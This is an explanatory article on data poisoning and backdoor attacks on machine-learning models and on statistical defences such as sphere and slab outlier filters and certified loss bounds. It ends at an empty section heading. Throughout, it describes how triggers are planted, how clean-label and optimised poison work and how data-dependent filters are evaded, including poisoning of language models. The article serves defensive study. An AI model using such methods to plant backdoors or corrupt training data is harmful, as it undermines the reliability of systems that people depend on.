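# Detecting backdoors and other poisoned examples by statistical analysis of training data

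## Data poisoning, backdoors and where a defender can look for them

Data poisoning means adding or altering examples in a machine-learning training set so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. Attackers can do this because the people who train a model rarely write its examples themselves. They gather product reviews, social-media feedback or insurance claims from strangers. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang note in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) that an attacker can inject data into such a system just by opening a user account. A defender can analyze the training set statistically to find examples that do not fit with the rest, then remove them or limit their influence on the model.

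*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) illustrates one kind of poisoning with photographs of animals. The attacker pastes a small red square onto a few of the training pictures and changes their labels to "dog". A model trained on this set still recognises a horse, but answers "dog" when the red square is pasted onto the horse. The hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and the red square is its trigger. The attack succeeds only if the trigger works on the inputs the attacker cares about and the model performs about as well on ordinary inputs as it would have without the poison.

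A backdoored model performs normally on ordinary inputs, so the usual check on a new model, testing it on examples held back from training, does not reveal the backdoor. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, measured this with handwritten digits. Their trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is normally dark, and they ran the attack for all 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. The error rate on unmarked digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, while marked digits received the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. They also built a backdoored traffic-sign detector and tested it on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck to it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

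### Kinds of poisoning

An availability attack raises the model's error on ordinary inputs. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes it from backdoor attacks and targeted attacks. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model misjudge a few particular inputs without altering them. Availability attacks are the easiest to notice because testing the model on trustworthy data reveals the errors, though not which training examples caused them.

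Poisoned examples also differ in whether a person inspecting the data could catch them. The red-square attack uses dirty labels. A picture of a horse is labeled "dog", which a person looking through the pictures might notice. In label flipping, the crudest dirty-label attack, the attacker changes only the labels. A clean-label poison is an example whose label looks correct.

A correctly labelled picture can also do harm. One method, feature collision, exploits the network's representations, which are the vectors of internal activations that a trained network produces for its inputs. A change of pixels too small for a person to notice can change a representation greatly. The attacker starts from a genuine picture of a dog and adjusts its pixels until its representation nearly matches that of a picture bearing the trigger. A person would still label the picture "dog". Training on it teaches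 the network to associate that region of the representations with "dog". A horse with the trigger has a representation in the same region, so the network later classifies it as a dog. Cinà and colleagues point out that if the victim retrains the whole network, the representations shift and the collision may vanish. Later attackers avoided this problem by optimising the poison against the full training process.

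### From spam filters to neural networks

Cinà and colleagues trace poisoning back to 2006 and to computer security, where programs already learned from data that attackers could supply. Spam filters were an early target. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam. Their attack emails contained whole dictionaries of ordinary words. Once the filter had trained on these emails as spam, the ordinary words in legitimate mail counted as evidence of spam. About 100 attack emails in a training set of 10,000 made the filter unusable. That 1% understates how much of the text was poisoned, because the attack emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. Nelson and colleagues also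 proposed a defence that measures how each email affects training and rejects those that do marked harm.

The term "data sanitization", meaning the removal of suspicious examples before training, comes from the same period. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues worked on intrusion detectors, which learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic already contains an attack, the detector learns to treat that attack as normal. The researchers split 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices, trained a small model on each slice, and used every model to classify each packet in the next 100 hours as normal or abnormal. They dropped the packets that too many models classified as abnormal and trained the final detector on the rest. For one detector, this raised the share of real attacks caught from zero to 100% on all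 three machines they monitored.

The method relied on attacks being brief, so that only a few slices would contain any given attack. When Cretu and colleagues put the same attack packet into every slice, and into the data for the final model, the detection rate fell to between 29% and 38%. They had built the voting models from the same traffic they wanted to clean, so a sustained attack could corrupt those models. Their remedy was to have different sites exchange models of abnormal traffic, which works as long as the attacker cannot poison all the sites at once.

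Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, turned the attack into an optimisation problem. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary whose position depends on only some of the training points. Biggio and colleagues mislabelled a digit, then altered it step by step in whichever direction most increased the classifier's error. A mislabelled 7 gradually straightened until it resembled a 1. With 100 training samples, the error rate was 2–5% when the single mislabelled digit was unaltered. Optimising that digit raised the error rate to 15–20%.

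According to Cinà and colleagues' timeline, backdoor poisoning appeared only in 2017, with *BadNets* among the first examples. In the same year, Steinhardt and colleagues showed how to calculate an approximate upper limit on the damage an availability attack can do to a filtered training set.

### What each side can do and know

A threat model states these assumptions, and a detection result means little without one. Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker add points but not change existing ones, reasoning that changing stored data would first require breaking into the system. Khaddaj and colleagues let the attacker pick a share of the existing examples and transform them. The poison fraction, usually written ε, therefore has a different denominator in each paper. Steinhardt and colleagues measure it relative to the clean data, so 30% means 30 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones,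 or 23% of the combined set. Khaddaj and colleagues measure it relative to the whole training set.

Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary more. Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker knows the clean data and the defender's algorithm, because relying on secrecy is poor security practice. Biggio and colleagues assume much the same, but concede that real attackers seldom see the training data, though they can often collect a similar set. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows neither the network's architecture nor how the defender trains it. A defence that stops this attacker may still fail against one who knows how the defence works.

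According to Cinà and colleagues, the defender may have up to four things: the training data with the poison in it, a separate clean sample, control over training, and the finished model's parameters. Filtering a training set requires the data, but recent papers disagree on whether it also requires a clean sample. The defender in *SCR* (2026) has a small labelled set of clean reference images, but does not know whether there is any poison, how much, or which class it targets. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* gives ten clean examples per class as a typical amount. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) allows none. A trusted sample is valuable because it gives the defender a standard that the attacker could not influence, but somebody has to confirm that it is clean. That is a small job for a set of ten animal classes, but it is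 much less clear what it would involve for text gathered from the whole web.

Statistical analysis of training data helps only a defender who has the poisoned data, and some defenders don't. In *BadNets*, a user pays a contractor to train the network, and the contractor is the attacker. The user would find no poison in their own dataset, because the contractor adds it later. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which studies language models, therefore treats a defender who trains on collected data separately from one who only receives a finished model.

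### Three places to look

A defender who inspects the training set may be able to identify suspicious examples and remove them before the model trains on them. With good records, the defender may also be able to trace who supplied them. However, finding a suspicious example does not prove that training on it would have produced a backdoor.

A defender can look for signs of a backdoor in the trained model, and some methods try to reconstruct the trigger. Many of these methods work without the training data, which makes them especially useful to anyone who downloads a model. But a defender who knows that a model has a backdoor still does not know which training examples caused it.

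At run time, a defender can examine each input for a trigger and may catch an attacker using one. This check finds nothing until the attacker uses the trigger. Cinà and colleagues note that it is useless against an availability attack, because the inputs that the model gets wrong are ordinary.

Later surveys divide defenses in nearly the same way. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates the removal of suspicious samples before training from methods that act during training and from later checks on models and inputs. A defender can use methods that act during training to limit what poison does without learning which examples were poisoned. Success at finding poisoned examples, bounding their effect or finding a backdoor in a model is therefore not evidence of success at the other two.

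### The statistics a filter uses

Cinà and colleagues give the reasoning behind most filters, which is that poisoned examples must differ from the rest of the data or they would have no effect on training. To measure the difference, a defender turns each example into a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, the count of each word, or the network's representation of the example. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

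The mean, or centroid, of a class is the average of its points. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean along a chosen direction, and its square root is the standard deviation. The covariance matrix is a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. The defender can use it to calculate the variance in any direction, including the one in which the points spread out most. An outlier is a point unusually far from the others by whatever measure the defender has chosen.

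Suppose that the clean examples of a class have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and that poison makes up 1% of the whole class and lies 10 units from the clean mean. The poison moves the class mean by only 0.1 but roughly doubles the variance, which depends on squared distances. If the poison lies just 1 unit away, the variance grows by about 1%, which is too little to notice. Whether poison stands out therefore depends on which statistics the defender computes as much as on the poison itself. The mean and variance are also hard to estimate from a small trusted sample. Ten clean examples give a rough mean, but the differences between them span at most nine directions of a representation that may have hundreds.

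The loss on an example measures how far the model's prediction is from the label, and training adjusts the model to make the total loss small. Poisoned and clean examples can differ in their loss during training, so some defenders also use loss to find the poisoned ones.

### Why rare poison makes false positives costly

A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. The share of flagged examples that are poisoned depends on both rates and on how rare poisoned examples are.

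Suppose 100 examples in a training set of 1,000,000 are poisoned. That number is realistic, since Khaddaj and colleagues cite effective attacks on web-scale datasets with roughly 100 poisoned examples. A detector that catches all 100 with a false positive rate of 1% would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 clean examples, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged examples would be poisoned. For half the flagged examples to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

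Cretu and colleagues' results contain a real case of this, although it involves alarms on live traffic rather than deletions from a training set. On their busiest machine, the detector caught all 99 attack packets among roughly 775,000, with a false positive rate of 0.10%. They divided the 100% detection rate by the false positive rate and reported a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000. Counted in packets, there were 99 true alarms and about 775 false ones.

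Larger training sets make detection harder if the attacker does not need to add more poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant for language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If the dataset were ten times larger and still contained 100 poisoned examples, the detector described above would flag about 100,000 clean examples.

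How much the mistakes matter depends on what the defender does next. Reading 10,099 examples to find 100 is slow. The defender also can't tell from the number of flags whether the set contains poison, because a clean set of a million would produce about 10,000 flags, and that number would vary by about 100 by chance if the mistakes were independent of one another. Deleting everything flagged is faster, because the defender need not know which flags were right, and it removes only about 1% of the data. But the clean examples lost this way are likely to be the unusual ones, which may be all the model has to learn from about a rare breed of dog. The defender then needs to know how much harm any missed poison can still do.

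## How Steinhardt, Koh and Liang bound the damage from poisoned data

Steinhardt and colleagues calculate a figure that the model's average loss should not exceed, whatever points the attacker adds. Such a figure is called a certificate, which is a proved bound on the damage any attack of a stated kind and size can do under stated assumptions. Theirs is approximate because two steps in the derivation are approximations. A defender could also estimate the harm from missed poison by trying every known attack against a filter and recording the worst result, but that would give no assurance about attacks nobody has thought of.

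### The game and the two filters

The calculation treats poisoning as a game. First, n clean points are drawn at random from the true distribution of the data. The attacker looks at them and adds εn poisoned points, where ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean points. The defender receives the mixture, deletes every point outside a feasible set, and trains on the rest. The attacker wants a high test loss, which is the average loss on fresh clean data, and the defender wants a low one.

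The model is a linear classifier with two classes, +1 and −1. It multiplies each entry of the input x by a weight and adds up the results. If θ stands for the list of weights, this sum is θ·x, and the model predicts +1 when the sum is positive and −1 when it is negative. Training looks for the θ with the smallest total hinge loss. On a point x with label y, the hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − y θ·x).

The hinge loss is zero for a point far enough onto the correct side, and it grows steadily as the point moves further onto the wrong side. Every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is an upper limit on the error rate. If the average is 0.07, the model gets at most 7% of the points wrong. The hinge loss is also convex in θ, meaning that the loss of a blend of two models never exceeds the same blend of their losses. Training therefore cannot get stuck at a solution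 that is only locally the best.

The defender needs a filter because the hinge loss is unbounded, so a single point placed far enough away can outweigh all the clean data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, point out that a defender who could directly minimise the number of misclassified training points would be much safer. If the attacker controlled a fraction ε of the whole training set, the error rate on the clean training points could rise by at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 3.1 percentage points for 3% poison. But this minimisation is computationally intractable in the worst case, so defenders use the hinge loss and limit how far away a point can be.

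Steinhardt and colleagues study two ways of setting that limit. The sphere filter keeps a point labelled +1 if it lies close enough to the mean of the positive class, μ₊:

‖x − μ₊‖ ≤ r₊

The double bars denote straight-line distance, and r₊ is a radius that the defender chooses. The slab filter considers only the point's position along the line joining the two class means:

|(x − μ₊)·(μ₊ − μ₋)| ≤ s₊

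For points labelled −1, the plus and minus subscripts are swapped. The product on the left is the point's distance from its class mean, measured along the line through the two means, multiplied by the distance between the means. If the means are 4 units apart and the threshold is 8, a point can be up to 2 units from its class mean along this line. The points that pass lie between two parallel planes.

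The defender uses both filters because each misses poisoned points that the other removes. Suppose that an image has 784 pixels and that each pixel varies independently around its class mean with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean image lies about 28 units from the mean, because the squared deviations add up to about 784. A sphere that keeps even half of the clean images therefore needs a radius of about 28. If the class means are only 4 units apart, the attacker can place a point 28 units away in the direction of the other class, far past that class's mean. Clean images have a standard deviation of only 1 along the line between the means, so a slab a few units wide excludes that point. The slab alone would not limit how far a point could lie from the mean in the other 783 directions.

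Both formulas use the true class means, so they define an oracle filter, which poison cannot influence. Nobody can build one in practice, but Steinhardt and colleagues analyse it because an attack that beats an oracle filter suggests that real filters may be vulnerable too. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes a practical substitute, in which the defender fits the filter to an initial clean dataset that the attacker cannot alter. A data-dependent filter computes its means from the training set being filtered, including any poison. The bound is simplest for an oracle filter.

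### From test loss to a number the defender can compute

Let C(θ) be the average loss of model θ on the n clean points. Let P(θ) be the sum of its losses on the poisoned points that pass the filter, divided by n. The aim is to bound the trained model's test loss, which nobody can compute exactly because it depends on unseen data.

Steinhardt and colleagues first replace the test loss with C(θ). This is an approximation, since a model can do better on its own training examples than on new ones.

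They then bound C(θ) from above by C(θ) + P(θ), the loss on the clean and poisoned data together. This bound holds because the hinge loss is never negative. It exceeds C(θ) by P(θ), so it is close to C(θ) when the trained model fits the poisoned data well and far above it when the model's loss on that data is high.

The filter also deletes some clean points, so the defender doesn't train on exactly the data that C(θ) + P(θ) describes. As their other approximation, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the model would have come out much the same if the filter had kept every clean point. This is reasonable for a mild filter, but their example threshold removes 30% of the data, which could change the model noticeably.

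Under that assumption, the defender chooses the θ that minimises C(θ) + P(θ), and the attacker chooses the poison that makes this minimum as large as possible. The result is the minimax loss:

M = max over feasible poison of ( min over θ of [C(θ) + P(θ)] )

Computing M directly would mean trying every possible set of εn poisoned points and training a model on each. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid this by swapping the order, so that the defender commits to a model first and the attacker responds. Moving second can only help the attacker, so the new value is at least as large as M. This is another true inequality. It also makes the attacker's problem easy to solve, because against a fixed model the most damaging choice is to put every poisoned point wherever the loss is greatest. For every θ, therefore,

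M ≤ U(θ) = C(θ) + ε × (the greatest loss of θ at any feasible point).

The θ in this formula is a reference model, which the defender does not have to use. No attack can push its total loss above U(θ). Training finds the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss cannot be higher than the reference model's. The trained model's loss on the clean points alone cannot be higher than its total loss, so it is also at most U(θ). Any reference model therefore gives a valid bound on M, and the θ that minimises U(θ) gives the tightest bound of this form.

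### A one-dimensional example

Suppose half the clean examples are positive and lie at +2, and the other half are negative and lie at −2. The model has a single weight θ between −1 and 1, with no constant term. The attacker may add 30 points for every 100 clean ones, so ε is 0.3. In one dimension the sphere and slab filters are equivalent, so a single radius around each class mean is enough. The average clean loss is max(0, 1 − 2θ), which is zero whenever θ is at least 0.5.

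With a radius of 1, a point labelled +1 must lie between 1 and 3 to pass the filter. For a positive θ, the attacker's best position is x = 1, where the loss is 1 − θ. At θ = 1, that loss and the clean loss are both zero, so U(1) = 0 and no attack can do any damage. Poisoned points labelled +1 between 1 and 3 still pass the filter, but they are harmless.

With a radius of 3, the attacker can put a point labelled +1 at −1, on the wrong side of zero. Its loss is 1 + θ, so for positive θ

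U(θ) = max(0, 1 − 2θ) + 0.3 × (1 + θ).

This falls from 1.3 at θ = 0 to 0.45 at θ = 0.5, then rises to 0.6 at θ = 1, so the certificate is 0.45. But at θ = 0.5 the clean loss is still zero, and all of the 0.45 is loss on the poison.

No attack within a radius of 3 can raise the clean loss. While θ is below 0.5, each small increase in θ reduces the clean loss at a rate of 2 and increases the loss on the poison at a rate of at most 0.3, so training never stops below 0.5. The figure of 0.45 is exact for M, because an attacker can push the combined loss that high, but it is a poor estimate of the clean loss because the derivation added P(θ).

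With a much larger radius, the attack succeeds. At a radius of 9, a point labelled +1 can lie at −7, where 30 poisoned points pull on θ with a strength of 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, more than the clean data's opposing pull of 2. Training then settles at θ = −1/7, which fits all the poisoned points perfectly and misclassifies every clean point.

| Filter radius | Worst position for a point labelled +1 (θ above 0) | Lowest U(θ) | Clean loss if all the poison goes there |
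|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 9 | −7 | 1.30 | 1.29 |

The bound is almost exact at a radius of 9, but at 3 it indicates serious damage that doesn't occur. This is because the bound starts rising once the radius exceeds 1, while the model's sign flips only once the radius exceeds about 8.7.

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of flip in a more realistic one-dimensional problem. Each class followed a bell curve, the weight could be only −1 or +1, and the model had a constant term. They proved that an optimal attack needs at most two positions, the two ends of the permitted range, each with the wrong label. If the poison is strong enough, it reverses the weight. Otherwise it only shifts the boundary between the classes. The reversal is harder when the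 permitted range is narrower and, in general, when the gap between the classes is wider relative to their spread.

They also proved a version of the bound for whole distributions instead of finite samples. This bound is the clean loss of the model trained on clean data, plus ε times a loss that depends on the width of the feasible set in the direction of that model's weights. It is close to the value of U(θ) at the clean model, and Suya and colleagues note that a different reference model might give a tighter bound.

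Their measurements suggest these quantities matter on real data too. For linear classifiers without a filter, they divided the distance between the classes by the width of the range open to the attacker. The ratio was 0.24 for handwritten 6s and 9s, where the best of several attacks with ε = 3% raised the error rate by 2.7 percentage points. For the Enron collection of spam and ordinary email, the ratio was 0.01 and the error rate rose by 31.9 points. They compared only seven datasets and describe the relationship as a correlation. Still, it is what we would expect from the bound, under which a filter helps by shrinking the feasible set relative to the gap between the classes.

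### Finding the bound and an attack together

With one weight, the lowest point of U(θ) is easy to find by hand. For images with hundreds of pixels, Steinhardt and colleagues use a procedure they call Algorithm 1. It starts with all the weights at zero and runs for εn rounds, one for each poisoned point. In each round it does the following:

1. Find the feasible point with the greatest loss under the current model.
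2. Use that loss to compute U(θ), and record the value if it is the lowest so far.
3. Add the point to a list of poisoned examples.
4. Adjust θ to reduce the clean loss plus ε times the loss at that point, while keeping the length of θ within a fixed limit ρ.

The lowest recorded value, U\*, is the upper bound. The list of points is an attack that somebody could actually carry out.

The hardest step is finding the worst point, the one with the highest hinge loss. This means making y θ·x as small as possible, which for the sphere and slab filters is a standard quadratic optimisation problem that a solver can handle once for each label. Text is harder because word counts must be whole numbers, which can make the problem very slow to solve. The defender can drop this requirement and still have a valid upper bound, since this only gives the attacker more options, but the resulting points may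 not correspond to real documents.

In the example with a radius of 3, the algorithm would start at θ = 0, where U is 1.3. The clean data would push θ upwards until it passed 0.5. Beyond that point the clean loss is zero, so only the poisoned points would affect θ, and they would move it back. With small steps, θ would hover around 0.5, and nearly every round would add a point at −1 labelled +1 or a point at +1 labelled −1. Training with these poisoned points gives a combined loss of 0.45, which matches the upper bound.

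Proposition 1 of the paper explains this agreement using a quantity called regret. In each round, the algorithm chooses a model θ before it knows which point will be added against it, and its loss for the round is U(θ). Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the lowest total loss that any single model, chosen with all the points known, would have had over the same rounds. Average regret is regret divided by the number of rounds.

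If A is the combined loss of a model trained on the clean data plus the listed poison, the proposition states that

A ≤ M ≤ U\* and U\* − A ≤ average regret.

The algorithm's average loss is an average of values of U(θ), so it is at least U\*, the lowest of those values. The best single model in hindsight is evaluated on the clean data plus εn poisoned points, each with a weight of 1/n. This is the poisoned training set, so that model's average loss is A. Average regret is the algorithm's average loss minus that model's, so U\* − A is at most the average regret.

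One of the three NIPS 2017 reviewers of the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues doubted the first part, A ≤ M, arguing that the algorithm's list of points is only an intermediate product and need not be the best attack. After Steinhardt and colleagues replied, the reviewer accepted that the inequality doesn't require the best attack. M is the maximum loss over all attacks, so the loss from any particular attack is at most M.

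If the step size is chosen well, the average regret of Algorithm 1 shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(εn). Four times as many poisoned points would therefore halve the guaranteed maximum gap between U\* and M, and Steinhardt and colleagues say the gap often closes faster. Even when the gap is small, M can be far from the clean loss. In the example with a radius of 3, the gap vanishes but the clean loss is still zero.

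Koh and colleagues later explained why this matters when ε is small. An attack designed to maximise the combined loss may choose poisoned points that the model doesn't fit. Those few points then have a high loss, but the model still fits the clean data and performs well on the test. Koh and colleagues improved the attack by requiring the poison to have a low loss under a bad model that the attacker wants the defender to learn. They wrote that it was an open question whether the same idea could tighten the upper bound.

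### When the poison can move the filter

The formula for U(θ) puts all the poison at the worst feasible point. This doesn't work for a data-dependent filter, because each poisoned point shifts the class means and so changes which other points pass the filter. The attacker therefore has to choose all the points jointly.

Steinhardt and colleagues treat the poison as a probability distribution that must pass the filter it helps to create. For a linear classifier with two classes, they show that the worst distribution needs at most four distinct points. Each class has one point with positive hinge loss, which does the damage, and one with zero loss, which can help move the class mean. An attacker who used two damaging points in the same class could merge them at their average position without changing the class mean or the expected loss.

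The filter's conditions then depend only on the inner products between seven vectors: the four poisoned points, the two clean class means and θ. The worst positions can therefore be found by solving a semidefinite program over a 7-by-7 matrix of these products. Solvers handle this type of convex problem efficiently. The program needs a fixed division of the attacker's poison among the four points, so Steinhardt and colleagues sample many divisions at random and keep the worst.

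The guarantees are weaker for data-dependent filters. A mixture of two permitted distributions may fail the filter, so Proposition 1 no longer applies and the upper bound may stay well above the best attack. Random sampling could also miss the worst division of the poison, which would make the computed bound slightly too low. The analysis is still worthwhile because real filters are data-dependent, and with enough poison they fail on data that an oracle filter protects.

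### Doubts about the assumptions

Two of the three NIPS reviewers questioned the paper's assumptions. One said the most important restrictive assumption was the use of training loss in place of test loss, but found it acceptable. In principle, an attacker could exploit the difference between the two by making the model overfit, so that it does well on the clean training points and badly on new data.

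Steinhardt and colleagues answer with an argument about regularization, which here means limiting the length of the weight vector θ to ρ. If every input has a length of at most R, then with probability 1 − δ the clean training loss and the test loss differ by no more than

ρR × ( √(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) ).

This holds for all permitted models at once, which is essential because the attacker influences which model the defender learns. An attack that makes the test loss high must also make the clean training loss high.

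For 99% confidence, the formula permits a difference of about 0.03 times ρR on Steinhardt and colleagues' dataset of 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and about 0.08 times ρR on their dataset of 1,800 images of dogs and fish. The product ρR must be at least 1, because otherwise the model would have a positive hinge loss on every point. They report worst-case losses below 0.1 on both datasets under an oracle filter, but these bounds don't include the permitted difference, which for the dogs and fish could be as large as the bound itself. By this argument, overfitting attacks become harmless with enough data and a tight enough limit on the weights, but on datasets of this size the measured test loss is better evidence that they are not a problem.

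Tightening the limit can also increase the loss. In the one-dimensional example with a radius of 1, if θ could not exceed 0.25, the clean loss would be 0.5 even without an attack, and the certificate would rise from 0 to 0.725. Koh and colleagues saw a similar effect on the Enron emails. They kept the poison fixed, varied the defender's regularization strength over a hundredfold range, and found that with a sphere filter the test error generally rose as regularization became stronger. They attributed this to a heavily restricted model being unable to fit both the poison and the clean data. They also took the result as a sign that their attacks did not work by overfitting.

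Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable view of regularization in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, where the defender adjusts the regularization strength using a small trusted dataset. The best strength increased with the amount of poison, and choosing it this way reduced the damage. A fixed strength could be too high, which lowered accuracy when there was no attack, or too low, which left the model easy to manipulate. The researchers caution that their threat model differs from Koh and colleagues', so the results are not directly comparable. Neither result contradicts the formula, which implies only that the training and test losses will be close to each other, even if both are high.

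Another reviewer thought that the approximations left "loose ends" and asked whether a defender could learn anything from the method about non-convex losses or other types of filter. The reviewer who had questioned Proposition 1 also warned against concluding that a dataset is safe because the method finds no weakness, and noted that an attack built for one classifier might not work on another. One complaint was that the word "certificate" has a strict meaning in complexity theory, which some readers might have in mind. This complaint has some merit, because the inequalities in the derivation are proved but a defender who relies on the final number also relies on the two approximations.

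### What the certificate covers

Under those assumptions, the certificate limits the average loss that an availability attack can cause in a model with a convex loss. Because the limit applies only to the average, a spam filter with a certified error rate of 7% could make all its errors on messages from one company. Koh and colleagues state that the derivation works only when the test data come from the same distribution as the clean training data, so the certificate does not cover attackers who target a few chosen inputs. Some later methods can certify individual predictions by training many models and having them vote.

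The defender also needs the clean data to compute C(θ), and somebody who has just collected a training set of unknown quality does not have that data. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using the method at the design stage, when a defender can test a proposed filter on datasets believed to be clean before relying on it elsewhere. The certificate then applies only to those datasets. To extend it to new data, the defender must judge that the new data are similar in relevant ways, such as how far apart the classes are.

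The calculation assumes that some poison will pass the filter and bounds the damage that poison can do, but it doesn't identify the poisoned points. Even when the certificate is zero, as in the example with a radius of 1, the filter could have missed every poisoned example.

The certificate does not cover backdoors because the test loss is averaged over ordinary inputs, on which a backdoored model performs normally. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) accordingly classifies the attacks that Steinhardt and colleagues studied as general data poisoning and lists backdoor attacks separately.

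The certificate does not extend to neural networks trained end to end, because their loss is not convex in the weights. The derivation assumes that training finds the model with the lowest total loss, but an attacker might steer a network into a poor solution that training cannot escape. The certificate can still apply to a linear classifier whose inputs come from a network with fixed weights. Steinhardt and colleagues used this approach for the dog and fish images, representing each image by 2,048 numbers from an existing network.

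Later researchers have tried to certify the training process itself. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) compute a region that contains every set of weights that training could reach, given the changes the attacker is allowed to make. They update the region after each training step, without changing how the model is trained. The guarantees hold for neural networks too, but the region may be much larger than the range of weights an attacker could really produce, in which case the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

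In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) remove that slack by writing the attack, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. The solution gives both the worst possible attack and an exact certificate, for one fixed set of starting weights and one fixed order of the training examples. Solving the problem takes a great deal of computation. With 100 training points and a linear model, the solver could prove the exact worst case within an hour only when the attacker flipped five labels or fewer. With more flips it still gave valid bounds, whereas earlier methods based on regions of weights certified an accuracy of 0% in all the paper's small experiments.

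To certify a model against backdoors, the optimisation would have to let the attacker alter the test inputs as well as the training data, so that it covered every permitted trigger along with every permitted set of poisoned examples. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues outline this extension, but their experiments cover only attacks that raise the error rate or stop training from converging.

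## What happened when the outlier filters were tested

Steinhardt and colleagues tested the sphere and slab filters on two image datasets and two text datasets, and Koh and colleagues later used the same four. MNIST-1-7 contains handwritten 1s and 7s, Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, Enron contains spam and ordinary email, and IMDB contains favourable and unfavourable film reviews. All the classifiers tested were linear.

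| Dataset | Clean training examples | Features per example | Test error without poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 pixels | 1% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 network activations | 1% |
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,166 words | 3% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 words | 12% |

Both groups measure poison against the clean data.

### Oracle filters

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested both filters in oracle form, with class means that poison could not influence. They set strict thresholds, at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter rejected the 30% of clean points furthest out by its own measure.

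With up to 30% poison, none of the attacks tested raised the test error on either image dataset above 4%. The certified limits were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. If the approximations behind the certificate hold, no attack, even one not yet devised, could do much more harm than those tested. Two simpler attacks, one of which only flipped labels, did much less damage, so testing only those would have made the filters look more effective than they were.

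The same filters failed on IMDB film reviews, where adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though the data had to get past an oracle filter. The upper bounds for both text datasets were well above the damage the attacks did, partly because the calculation didn't require word counts to be whole numbers.

The filters leave an attacker much more room on IMDB. A sphere has to contain most of the clean points, and every extra feature spreads those points further from their mean. In the earlier example of 784 independent pixels, a typical image lay about 28 units from its class mean. With 89,527 such features, the distance would be about 299. Many words in a film review have nothing to do with whether the reviewer liked the film, so they enlarge the sphere without moving the class means apart. The slab restricts only one of the 89,527 dimensions.

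Dogfish and Enron both have slightly more features than training examples, but Enron is far easier to attack, so the number of features is not the whole explanation. Suya and colleagues measured the distance between the classes along the direction of the trained model's weights and divided it by the spread of the points in that direction. The result was 6.3 for MNIST-1-7, 5.1 for Dogfish and only 1.2 for Enron.

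A classifier can have a low test error and still be vulnerable to poisoning. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary between the classes, the error without poison fell from 2.9% to 0.2%. With no filter in place, 3% poison still raised the error by 33 percentage points.

### Filters fitted to the poisoned data

Steinhardt and colleagues then repeated the image tests with data-dependent filters, which computed the class means from the clean and poisoned points together. With 30% poison, the test error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. Random guessing would give an error of about 50%.

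The poison did this by moving the class means. Suppose the two classes are equally large and the attacker puts all the poison into one of them. That class then has 30 poisoned points for every 50 clean ones, so the poison makes up 37.5% of the class and moves its mean 37.5% of the way towards the mean of the poisoned points. When one class mean moves sideways, the line joining the two means turns, and the slab turns with it. On MNIST-1-7, the turned slab accepted points far beyond the other class's mean that the original slab would have rejected. The sphere filter did not stop them either.

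By the same calculation, 5% poison moves the mean only 9% of the way. MNIST-1-7 was still safe at that level. The worst average loss was 0.12, so the classifier misclassified at most 12% of the clean training points. Results on Dogfish were similar.

These attacks came from the semidefinite program introduced with the derivation of the bound. The solver searches for the 7-by-7 table of inner products that maximizes the loss on the poisoned points while every one of them passes the filter, rather than searching through each point's 784 coordinates. "Semidefinite" refers to the condition a table must meet for real vectors to have those inner products. Because the table meets it, Steinhardt and colleagues could recover actual points from the table and train on them. The errors of 40% and 22% are therefore measured results of real attacks, and a better attack might cause larger errors.

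### Three more scores

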